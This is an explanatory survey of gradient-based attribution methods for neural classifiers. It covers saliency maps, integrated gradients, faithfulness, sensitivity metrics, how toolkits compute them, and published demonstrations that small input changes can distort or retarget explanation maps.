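# How sensitive are sensitivity-based explanations, and when do gradient attributions fail to be faithful?

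## What is a gradient explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and outputs one score per class, but this output doesn't show which pixels mattered. Many methods have been built to show this, and most return an attribution, which scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, a laboratory measurement) for its part in one prediction. A gradient explanation takes these feature scores from the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each feature. It is called a saliency map when drawn as an image.

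In *How Sensitive are Sensitivity-Based Explanations?*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) asked how much such explanations change when the input changes slightly. Large changes give a user reason to distrust the explanation. But a stable explanation can still be wrong about the model. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on its faithfulness.

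### The gradient as a score

Fix one class and write $f(x)$ for its logit, the raw score the classifier gives that class before it turns its scores into probabilities. The input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The gradient explanation at $x$ is the vector

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

Each entry is the rate at which the logit rises as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. Its sign shows whether a small increase in the feature would push the prediction up or down, and its absolute value shows by how much. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gave an early statement of the idea, using class probabilities instead of logits.

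Their experiment with iris flowers shows how local such an explanation is. The classifier had to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species that shared a single label. The explanations for *Iris setosa* pointed to a smaller petal area than *versicolor*'s, and those for *Iris virginica* pointed to a larger one. A single feature ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

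Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to explain deep image classifiers. One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, so the method takes very little compute. For a colour image, they kept the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three channels. They used logits rather than probabilities. When describing a related technique, which generates an image to maximise a class score, they explained that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

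Their argument for reading importance off the gradient starts from a linear model, where the reading is safe. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, offer a convenient one, which predicts the capital $C$ that two investments will produce in ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$ at every input. Suppose an investor puts 1,000 into the first investment and 50 into the second, so the model predicts 1,550. If the investor instead puts 100 less into the first and 20 more into the second, the gradient implies a change of $-105 + 200 = 95$, which matches the new prediction of 1,645. The gradient gives the exact change in the prediction for input changes of any size.

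Deep networks are not linear, so Simonyan and colleagues used the first-order Taylor expansion, $f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$, which treats the network as linear near one image. How far from the image this approximation holds depends on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. The approximation is not guaranteed to hold for the changes people usually have in mind, such as removing an object from a photograph.

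### Scores that add up to the prediction

Even for the linear model, we can ask either how much each investment matters per unit or how much of the total it supplied. The second investment matters almost ten times as much per unit as the first, but the first supplied 1,050 of the 1,550. Ancona and colleagues call attributions of per-unit effects local and attributions of shares of the total global, although both concern a single prediction. Calculating shares requires a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Here the baseline is no investment at all.

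The simplest way to get shares is to multiply the gradient by the input:

$$\text{gradient times input}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe this as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. On the investment model it correctly returns 1,050 and 500. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that on images where black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up on the map, however much the classifier depends on it.

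Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

A sum over 20 to 300 points on the line usually approximates the integral well enough. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the line. Gradient times input satisfies completeness only for linear models. For example, $f = x_1 x_2$ outputs 1 at the point $(1, 1)$, but gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2.

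On the same function, integrated gradients with the baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature one half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the second feature all the credit, because only that feature changes along the path. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use this example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* to point out that both answers are correct relative to their baselines. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features, so it cannot by itself show that the scores are right.

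The choice of baseline therefore matters. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that carries no signal and for which the model's score is near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. Sarpong and Commey question zero as a default for images because black pixels are features too.

SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that raw gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivatives at one pixel along a short path between two images that no person could tell apart. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives swung widely. Their remedy is to average over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

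$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel value range worked well, and that using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They chose these settings by looking at the maps because they had no quantitative test.

### Other methods, and what access they need

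*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass. According to the paper, the result is no longer a true gradient. Occlusion, as used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a grey square across the image and records how the classifier's output changes. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it, the top label became "tennis ball". LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), queries the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a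 time, measures how each changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over all possible orders.

Occlusion, LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP only require query access to the model. The gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad need derivatives, which in practice requires the model's weights or an interface that returns gradients. Guided backpropagation also needs access to individual layers, because it changes the rule for passing signals back through them. A faster variant of SHAP for deep networks also works through the network's components.

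These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The literature uses "sensitivity" for three things. One is the model's own sensitivity, which is how much its output changes when the input changes. The gradient measures this, which is why Smilkov and colleagues call saliency maps "sensitivity maps" and Yeh and colleagues speak of sensitivity-based explanations.

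Explanation sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes. One measure, the max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues, is the largest such change within a given small distance of the input. Explanation sensitivity can differ greatly from the model's own sensitivity. In the investment model, the output changes strongly with the second investment, but the gradient is the same everywhere, so the gradient explanation has zero sensitivity.

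The integrated gradients paper also uses "sensitivity" as the name of an axiom. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Plain gradients break this axiom. For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, although $x$ accounts for the whole rise from the baseline at zero. This is usually called saturation. A second part of the axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. Neither part limits how much the scores may change between two neighbouring inputs.

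### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce highly plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

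Useful explanations can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented the model. They conclude that user performance does not measure faithfulness. They also reject human judgement of an explanation's quality as a test, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

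This rules out judging a saliency map by looking at it, which is the most natural way to assess one. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) examined an image that a network had classified as a camera and found most of the high-gradient pixels outside the camera. This was still true after the researchers blacked out areas to the left of the camera and above it. Either those pixels somehow matter to the network or the gradient is a poor measure of importance, and the map looks equally odd in both cases. Smilkov and colleagues likewise allow that the noise in raw gradient maps might accurately reflect how the network decides.

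Jacovi and Goldberg find that the tests researchers use for faithfulness rely on three assumptions, and they leave open whether those assumptions are sound.

- *The model assumption:* two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently is then unfaithful. The assumption is doubtful if "reasoning" includes internal steps, since two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result.
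- *The prediction assumption:* on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that jumps between two near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs is then unfaithful. Only with some such assumption does explanation sensitivity count as evidence about faithfulness.
- *The linearity assumption:* some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. This licenses erasure tests, which delete the highest-scoring parts and check whether the decision changes. The product $x_1 x_2$ violates it, because neither feature contributes anything without the other.

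Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues added when they revised their paper, compares the output changes an explanation predicts with those that occur.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and must go wrong on some inputs. Practically any method therefore has counterexamples, and finding one is little evidence about whether the method is good enough for a given job. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or in a particular region of the input space. This approach suits the gradient, which is exact for a linear model and gets worse as curvature grows. They leave the exact form of a scale for faithfulness as a challenge to the field.

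### Who uses these explanations, and what a wrong one costs

Developers use attributions to find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a chemistry network, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture. Auditors may also need to know whether a model relies on something it should not.

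"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and suggests that specialists might use the maps to decide borderline cases. Baehrens and colleagues explained predictions of whether a compound causes mutations, to help chemists choose which modifications to try.

These cases offer different kinds of evidence. Anyone could confirm the architectural flaw by inspecting the network, independently of the attribution. The retinal maps highlighted lesions that people could see, and the chemical explanations matched what chemists already knew about toxic groups. That agreement is reassuring, but it measures how plausible the explanations are to people rather than how faithful they are to the model.

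An experiment with artificial DNA shows how a gradient map can mislead. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on sequences 200 letters long. Positive sequences contained both the patterns GATA and CAGATG, while negative ones contained only one of them. A network cannot separate these classes reliably without using both patterns, and this one separated them well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). On the sequence they display, gradient times input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, gave both patterns large scores. One displayed sequence, in a paper that promotes a rival method, is weak evidence about how often this happens. But a biologist studying real DNA, without knowing which patterns mattered, would have seen a clean map showing one pattern and had no reason to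 look for the other.

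## How sensitive did the 2019 study find these explanations to be?

Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 7 nearly the same score before and after someone adds faint noise to the image, but the saliency map highlights different strokes each time. A user who saw only one map would have no reason to doubt it, but would not know which to believe after seeing both. Yeh and colleagues raised this problem in January 2019.

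Later that year the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. This version put infidelity first. According to its abstract, the least sensitive explanation is a "vacuous constant explanation", which gives every input the same scores.

### Max-sensitivity, average-sensitivity and the Lipschitz ratio

Write $\Phi(x)$ for the explanation of a fixed model's output at the input $x$. Its max-sensitivity within a radius $r$ is

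$$S_{\max}(\Phi, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|.$$

To compute it exactly, one would explain every input $y$ within distance $r$ of $x$ and keep the largest difference from the original explanation. Average-sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over inputs $y$ picked at random from the same neighbourhood:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(\Phi, x, r) = \mathbb{E}_y\,\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|.$$

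*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends looking at the maximum, which is the most that any small change can alter an explanation, even when the average effect of ordinary noise seems acceptable. One large deviation may matter in a high-stakes setting.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, had already proposed a closely related measure, the local Lipschitz ratio. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

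$$S_{\text{Lip}}(\Phi, x, r) = \max_{0 < \|y - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|y - x\|}.$$

This division causes trouble for ReLU networks, which are the usual kind. The function $\text{ReLU}(x)$ has gradient 0 below zero and 1 above it. At $x = -0.001$, a step of just over 0.001 changes the gradient by 1, so the ratio is about 1,000. At $x = -0.000001$ the ratio is about a million, and it grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Max-sensitivity is 1 at both points, provided the radius reaches past zero. A deep ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient can jump wherever two pieces meet. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are bounded, which is the main reason Yeh and colleagues prefer it. No permitted input is further than $r$ away, so $S_{\max} \le r \, S_{\text{Lip}}$.

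Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimated their ratio with Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. They allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. For categorical data, where adding a little noise is meaningless, they instead compared each input with its neighbours in the test set. They warned that no single value of the ratio is ideal, and used it only to compare methods.

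The same warning applies to max-sensitivity, because a low score is easy to get. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) formalizes the point made in the NeurIPS abstract, using an explainer that draws one random vector and returns it for every input and every model. The explanation never changes, so its sensitivity is exactly zero, but it contains no information about any prediction.

### When the explanation changes more than the prediction

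We can measure the sensitivity of the prediction in the same way, as the largest change in $f$ within the radius. Call this $S_f$, and suppose the explanation's max-sensitivity is $R$ times as large. Some single nearby input must then change the explanation at least $R$ times as much as it changes the prediction. The proof takes two lines. Let $y^*$ be the input that changes the explanation most. Then

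$$\|\Phi(y^*) - \Phi(x)\| = S_{\max} = R\,S_f$$
$$\ge R\,|f(y^*) - f(x)|,$$

because the prediction cannot change by more than $S_f$ anywhere in the neighbourhood.

The proof rules out the possibility that a large $R$ compares two unrelated inputs, one that disturbs the explanation and another that leaves the prediction alone. It also holds for a finite set of sampled inputs in place of the whole neighbourhood, so when we measure the ratio by sampling, at least one of the samples must have the property.

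$R$ is hard to interpret on its own because the explanation and the prediction have different units. A raw gradient is in logits per unit of pixel value, while the prediction is in logits. If we record brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every raw gradient shrinks by a factor of 255, and $R$ shrinks with them, even though the model's behaviour and the images are the same. A ratio above 1 therefore has no special meaning. Ratios are informative when they compare explanations or models in the same units.

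### Curvature sets a limit for gradients

For a gradient explanation, sensitivity comes directly from curvature. If $f$ has second derivatives throughout the neighbourhood, the change in the gradient between $x$ and $x + \delta$ is the Hessian, the matrix of those second derivatives, added up along the line between the two points:

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla^2 f(x + t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

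Let $L$ be the most that the Hessian stretches any vector of length 1, anywhere within distance $r$ of $x$. The integral is then no longer than $L\|\delta\|$, and since $\|\delta\| \le r$,

$$S_{\max}(\nabla f, x, r) \le L\,r.$$

The bound is curvature times radius, with distances measured in the Euclidean norm. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient has zero sensitivity, as in the investment example. For the product $f = x_1 x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$ and the curvature is $L = 1$. Shifting the first feature by 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.1, the most the bound allows.

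The bound is much less useful for networks that are close to ReLU networks. Yeh and colleagues work with softplus, a smooth function that closely approximates ReLU. A sharper version, $\log(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$, comes closer to ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$. With $\beta = 100$ and a radius of 0.1, the bound at that peak is $25 \times 0.1 = 2.5$. But the function's slope stays between 0 and 1, so its gradient cannot change by more than 1. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the curvature at the kink becomes infinite and the bound gives no information, while the true max-sensitivity remains at most 1.

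Many methods multiply the gradient by the input, and this affects sensitivity too. With $\odot$ for multiplication feature by feature, the change in such an explanation splits into two parts:

$$y \odot \Phi(y) - x \odot \Phi(x) = y \odot \big(\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\big) + (y - x) \odot \Phi(x).$$

If no feature in the neighbourhood exceeds $m$ in absolute value, it follows that

$$S_{\max}(x \odot \Phi) \le m\,S_{\max}(\Phi) + r\,\|\Phi(x)\|.$$

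The first term is the old sensitivity, scaled by the size of the features. The second remains even when the original explanation never changes. In the investment model, putting one more unit into the second investment doesn't change the gradient, but it raises that investment's share of the total by 10. A method that reports shares should reflect this change, so zero sensitivity would be a flaw.

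### The figures for ordinary models

Yeh and colleagues tested explanations on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). They averaged their results over 50 images. For each image, they made 50 copies, randomly changing each pixel value by at most 0.1, and explained every copy. They scaled each explanation to unit length before comparing it with the original image's explanation, so that the overall size of the scores did not affect the comparison.

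For the plain gradient on MNIST, max-sensitivity was 0.86. On CIFAR-10 the researchers multiplied the gradient by the image, and the figure was 1.15.

Since the explanations have unit length, we can convert these distances into angles. Two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so the distance is 0 if they point the same way, about 1.41 at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A max-sensitivity of 0.86 therefore corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees, and 1.15 to about 70 degrees. The conversion is rough because the figures are averages of distances. Two unrelated random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. On CIFAR-10, then, whichever of the 50 noisy copies changed the explanation most turned it, on average, most of the way towards an unrelated one.

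The MNIST network was more than 99 per cent accurate and the CIFAR-10 network 94 per cent. The table gives the max-sensitivity of each method without smoothing. "Multiplied" means the researchers multiplied the scores by the image minus a baseline of zero. This is the standard form of integrated gradients.

| Method | MNIST, not multiplied | MNIST, multiplied | CIFAR-10, multiplied | ImageNet, multiplied |
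|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| SHAP | – | 0.35 | 0.93 | – |

Integrated gradients changed less than the plain gradient in every column, though the gap on CIFAR-10 was small. We should expect some difference, because the method averages gradients along a line from the baseline to the input, and points near the baseline hardly move when noise shifts the input. Guided backpropagation was about as sensitive as the plain gradient.

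SHAP explanations changed less than those from the gradient methods on both datasets where Yeh and colleagues got usable results from SHAP. On ImageNet it returned only noise. But its sensitivity of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 still corresponds to a change of about 55 degrees, so methods that use no derivatives can be sensitive too. Some of that change may come from SHAP itself, since the version they used estimates its scores by random sampling and can return slightly different scores for the same image.

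Multiplying by the input lowered every sensitivity figure on MNIST, probably because most of an MNIST image is black. Multiplication sets the scores of black pixels to zero and keeps them small after noise of at most 0.1, so much of the image contributes little to the difference between the maps. This makes the map steadier without changing the underlying gradient.

The gap between datasets is also hard to interpret, because the networks differed and a limit of 0.1 per pixel allows more total noise in a larger image. If the noise is uniform, its typical Euclidean length is about 1.6 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 3.2 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The higher CIFAR-10 figures therefore do not establish that gradients are inherently less stable on photographs.

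### What random sampling misses

Random noise alone produced these large changes. The largest change among fifty samples is only a lower bound on the true maximum, which may be much larger in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

For a model whose gradient changes only with the total brightness of an MNIST image, and in proportion to it, sampling would give about a twentieth of the true max-sensitivity. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 raises the total by 78.4. Random noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, so most of it cancels out, and the largest change in the total over 50 draws would be around 4. More samples would help very little, because random noise almost never brightens nearly every pixel. A deliberate search for a damaging change to the input can do far better.

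For this reason, a high sampled score is stronger evidence than a low one. If random noise turns an explanation by 70 degrees, the explanation is sensitive at that radius, but a small turn doesn't rule out a nearby perturbation that would change the explanation more.

Scaling also affects the result. For the gradient multiplied by the input on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Yeh and colleagues list a max-sensitivity of 0.56 in their main table but 2.32 in the appendix to the NeurIPS version. Two vectors of unit length can be at most 2 apart, so the appendix figure must come from a different scaling or from an error.

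### How current software computes it

Researchers now mostly compute max-sensitivity with ready-made toolkits, which use different settings. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, draws 10 samples by default and changes each feature by at most 0.02. It divides the change in the explanation by the length of the original explanation and does not scale the new one. Its documentation repeats the objection that the Lipschitz ratio may be unbounded because explanations may be discontinuous.

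Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, draws 200 samples with a noise bound of 0.2, ten times Captum's. It can return no score when the noise changes the model's prediction, but this option is off by default. With it off, a user may blame the explanation for a change that began in the model. The Quantus page on average-sensitivity lists uniform noise in the function's signature but Gaussian noise in the description of the same setting.

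In attribench, another evaluation library, the user chooses the radius and the number of samples. The code divides each explanation by its largest absolute score and then takes the Euclidean distance.

These choices can change which explanation method looks more stable. If noise doubles every score in an explanation, the 2019 procedure and attribench both give a sensitivity of 0, because the direction is the same, but Captum gives 1. If noise turns an explanation by 90 degrees without changing its length, the 2019 procedure and Captum both give 1.41. The attribench score depends on how spread out the explanation is. It is 1.41 if all the weight moves from one pixel to another, but about 40 if all 784 pixels have scores of equal size. A method that produces diffuse maps would look far less stable under attribench than one that produces sparse maps. Quantus also allows taking absolute values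 first, which hides any change of sign. If every score flips from positive to negative, taking absolute values lowers the sensitivity from its highest possible value to zero.

Recent papers differ in the same way. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, uses 10 samples and a radius of 0.02 and scales explanations to unit length. It divides the change by the length of the noise, so the score it calls max-sensitivity is a sampled Lipschitz ratio. The paper states that the score is an approximation, not an exact worst-case bound. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, reports the maximum and the average, and adds uniform noise separately to each kind of input the model takes.

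| Source | Largest change per feature | Samples | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.1 | 50 | Each explanation to unit length |
| Captum | 0.02 | 10 | Change divided by length of original explanation |
| Quantus | 0.2 (noise bound) | 200 | Change divided by a norm |
| attribench | User's choice | User's choice | Largest absolute score in each explanation set to 1 |
| *FRInGe* | 0.02 | 10 | Unit length, then change divided by length of noise |

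Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same radius, number of samples, norm and scaling. For a smooth model, the curvature bound is ten times higher at Quantus's default radius than at Captum's, not counting any difference in scaling.

The samples are small partly because of the computation required, since every noisy copy needs a new explanation. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation, so 50 copies of one image take 1,000 to 15,000.

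A directed search takes even longer. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), a study of whether explanation methods perform equally well across genders, replaced random noise with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted radius. One run on one model and dataset took 40 to 60 minutes without the sensitivity measure and 10 hours with it. The search can still miss the largest change in the explanation, which is the quantity in the definition, because the input that most increases prediction error may not be the one that changes the explanation most.

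## How far can a small change to the input move an explanation?

Random noise shows how an explanation behaves under ordinary disturbances. To find how far a small change can move an explanation, researchers have searched for the one that distorts it most, and in the most demanding experiments they tried to make the attribution map match a picture chosen beforehand. In most of these experiments, the model stays fixed, the change to the input is too small for people to notice, and the predicted class must stay the same.

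### Random noise and worst-case search

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They explained each prediction with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Before comparing maps, they took the absolute values of the scores and scaled them to add up to 1, so that a change in overall size would not affect the comparison.

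As a baseline, they moved every pixel value by the same amount, up or down at random. With a step of 8 grey levels out of 255, for each of the three methods, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. An image of 224 by 224 has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2 per cent of their top 1,000.

This overlap figure overstates the damage done by random noise, because pixels with similar scores can trade places across the cut-off while the map looks much the same. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only local patches. After the noise, a user would probably still identify the same region as important, but not the same individual pixels.

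The searches reduced the overlap and the rank correlation between maps far more than random noise of the same size did. One search lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Both kept to the same limit per pixel and barely changed the model's confidence. Moving the centre of mass produced the changes that people would notice most.

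In a third search, Ghorbani and colleagues tried to concentrate the scores in a region they had chosen. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the search moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. They give no average result for this search because each image needs its own target region.

The searches changed integrated gradients maps the least, but still substantially. The problem extends beyond attributions to influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, a change of 8 grey levels, found by search, left on average only two of the five most influential training images in the top five.

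In an example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, a ResNet classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, but the two gradient maps were very different. The researchers found the copy by maximising their Lipschitz ratio, which took too much computation on photographs of this size to repeat for more than a few images. The pair proves that such cases exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

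The researchers could search more widely on MNIST, where they examined 100 digits. Every method's explanations changed noticeably, and LIME's changed most. They concluded that methods which query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, are less stable than gradient-based ones.

This seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues, who found SHAP less sensitive than the gradient methods. Two differences between the measures could explain this. Yeh and colleagues scaled every explanation to unit length, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's definition of the Lipschitz ratio has no such step, so a method that returns larger numbers gets a larger ratio. The ratio also divides by the distance between the two inputs, so when that distance is very small, slight random variation in LIME and SHAP scores can look like extreme sensitivity.

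### Maps that match a chosen picture

A user who sees a map break up into scattered dots might at least realize that something is wrong. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) removed that clue by making the altered map look like an ordinary explanation of something else.

They drew random pairs of ImageNet photographs and used the explanation map of one photograph as the target for the other. They then altered the other photograph to bring its map close to the target while keeping the network's outputs for all classes unchanged. In one example, a picture of a dog ended up with the explanation map of a cat. In another, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", and the map displayed those words.

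The experiment covered six methods, with 100 runs for each on VGG-16, a standard convolutional network:

- the plain gradient;
- gradient times input;
- integrated gradients;
- guided backpropagation;
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer according to what each unit contributed;
- pattern attribution, which changes the backward pass by combining the weights with patterns learned from data.

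The altered maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, including integrated gradients, which was the hardest to disturb in the earlier experiments. No image changed class, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001.

Dombrowski and colleagues got similar results for the plain gradient on three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. On CIFAR-10 they tested only layer-wise relevance propagation. The search needs the model's derivatives, so these results show what someone with access to the model can do. They do not measure how often a chosen map would appear by accident, which with random noise would be practically never.

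### Why such small changes are enough

Part of the answer is the number of inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the simplest model in which a gradient can change at all, a weighted sum followed by one curved function, $S(x) = g(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$. To first order, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by the Hessian times $\delta$, so the relative change in the score of feature $i$ is

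$$\frac{(\nabla^2 S\,\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\,(w \cdot \delta).$$

Suppose each feature may move by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice moves every feature by the full amount in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives

$$w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The relative change therefore grows with the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and all $d$ weights are equal in size, each is $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the sum is $\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the sum is about 55. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the sum is about 388. Equal weights give the largest possible sum. If only one weight were nonzero, the sum would be 1 for an image of any size.

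With random signs, most of the terms in $w \cdot \delta$ cancel, and its typical size is $\epsilon$. With equal weights, the change found by search is about 55 times as effective as random noise on a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times as effective on the larger image, although it changes no pixel by more than the noise does. Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 explanations harder to disturb than ImageNet ones, as this analysis predicts, but they used different networks for the two datasets.

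In the simple model, however, every feature's score changes by the same factor, because the right-hand side of the first formula does not depend on $i$. The map gets brighter or darker but keeps the same pattern, and scaling the scores to add up to 1 would remove the effect. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, the input change that alters the scores most in this model is also the one that alters the output most. The model explains why many small changes add up, but not how a map can move from a truck to a cloud while the prediction stays the same.

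A small change to the input can change a ReLU network's gradient only if it switches at least one ReLU on or off. For example, a ReLU network can compute $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ exactly as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At the input $(0.501, 0.500)$, the output is 0.501 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.500, 0.501)$, the output is still 0.501, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Changing each feature by 0.001 therefore moves all the importance from the first feature to the second.

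For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the explanation fastest and the direction that changes the prediction score fastest. They report that the two can be at right angles, so a search on a real network can change the explanation with little effect on the output.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. Inputs that receive the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. For a function of two features, the surface is a contour line. The contour lines of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ have a corner where the two features are equal, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees from one side of the corner to the other. In general, the surface must bend for an explanation to change while the output stays fixed.

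Their theorem limits the change by the amount of bending. Let $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ be the gradient scaled to unit length, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs on the same surface. For a network that uses softplus with sharpness $\beta$,

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p, p_0) \le \beta\,C\,d(p, p_0).$$

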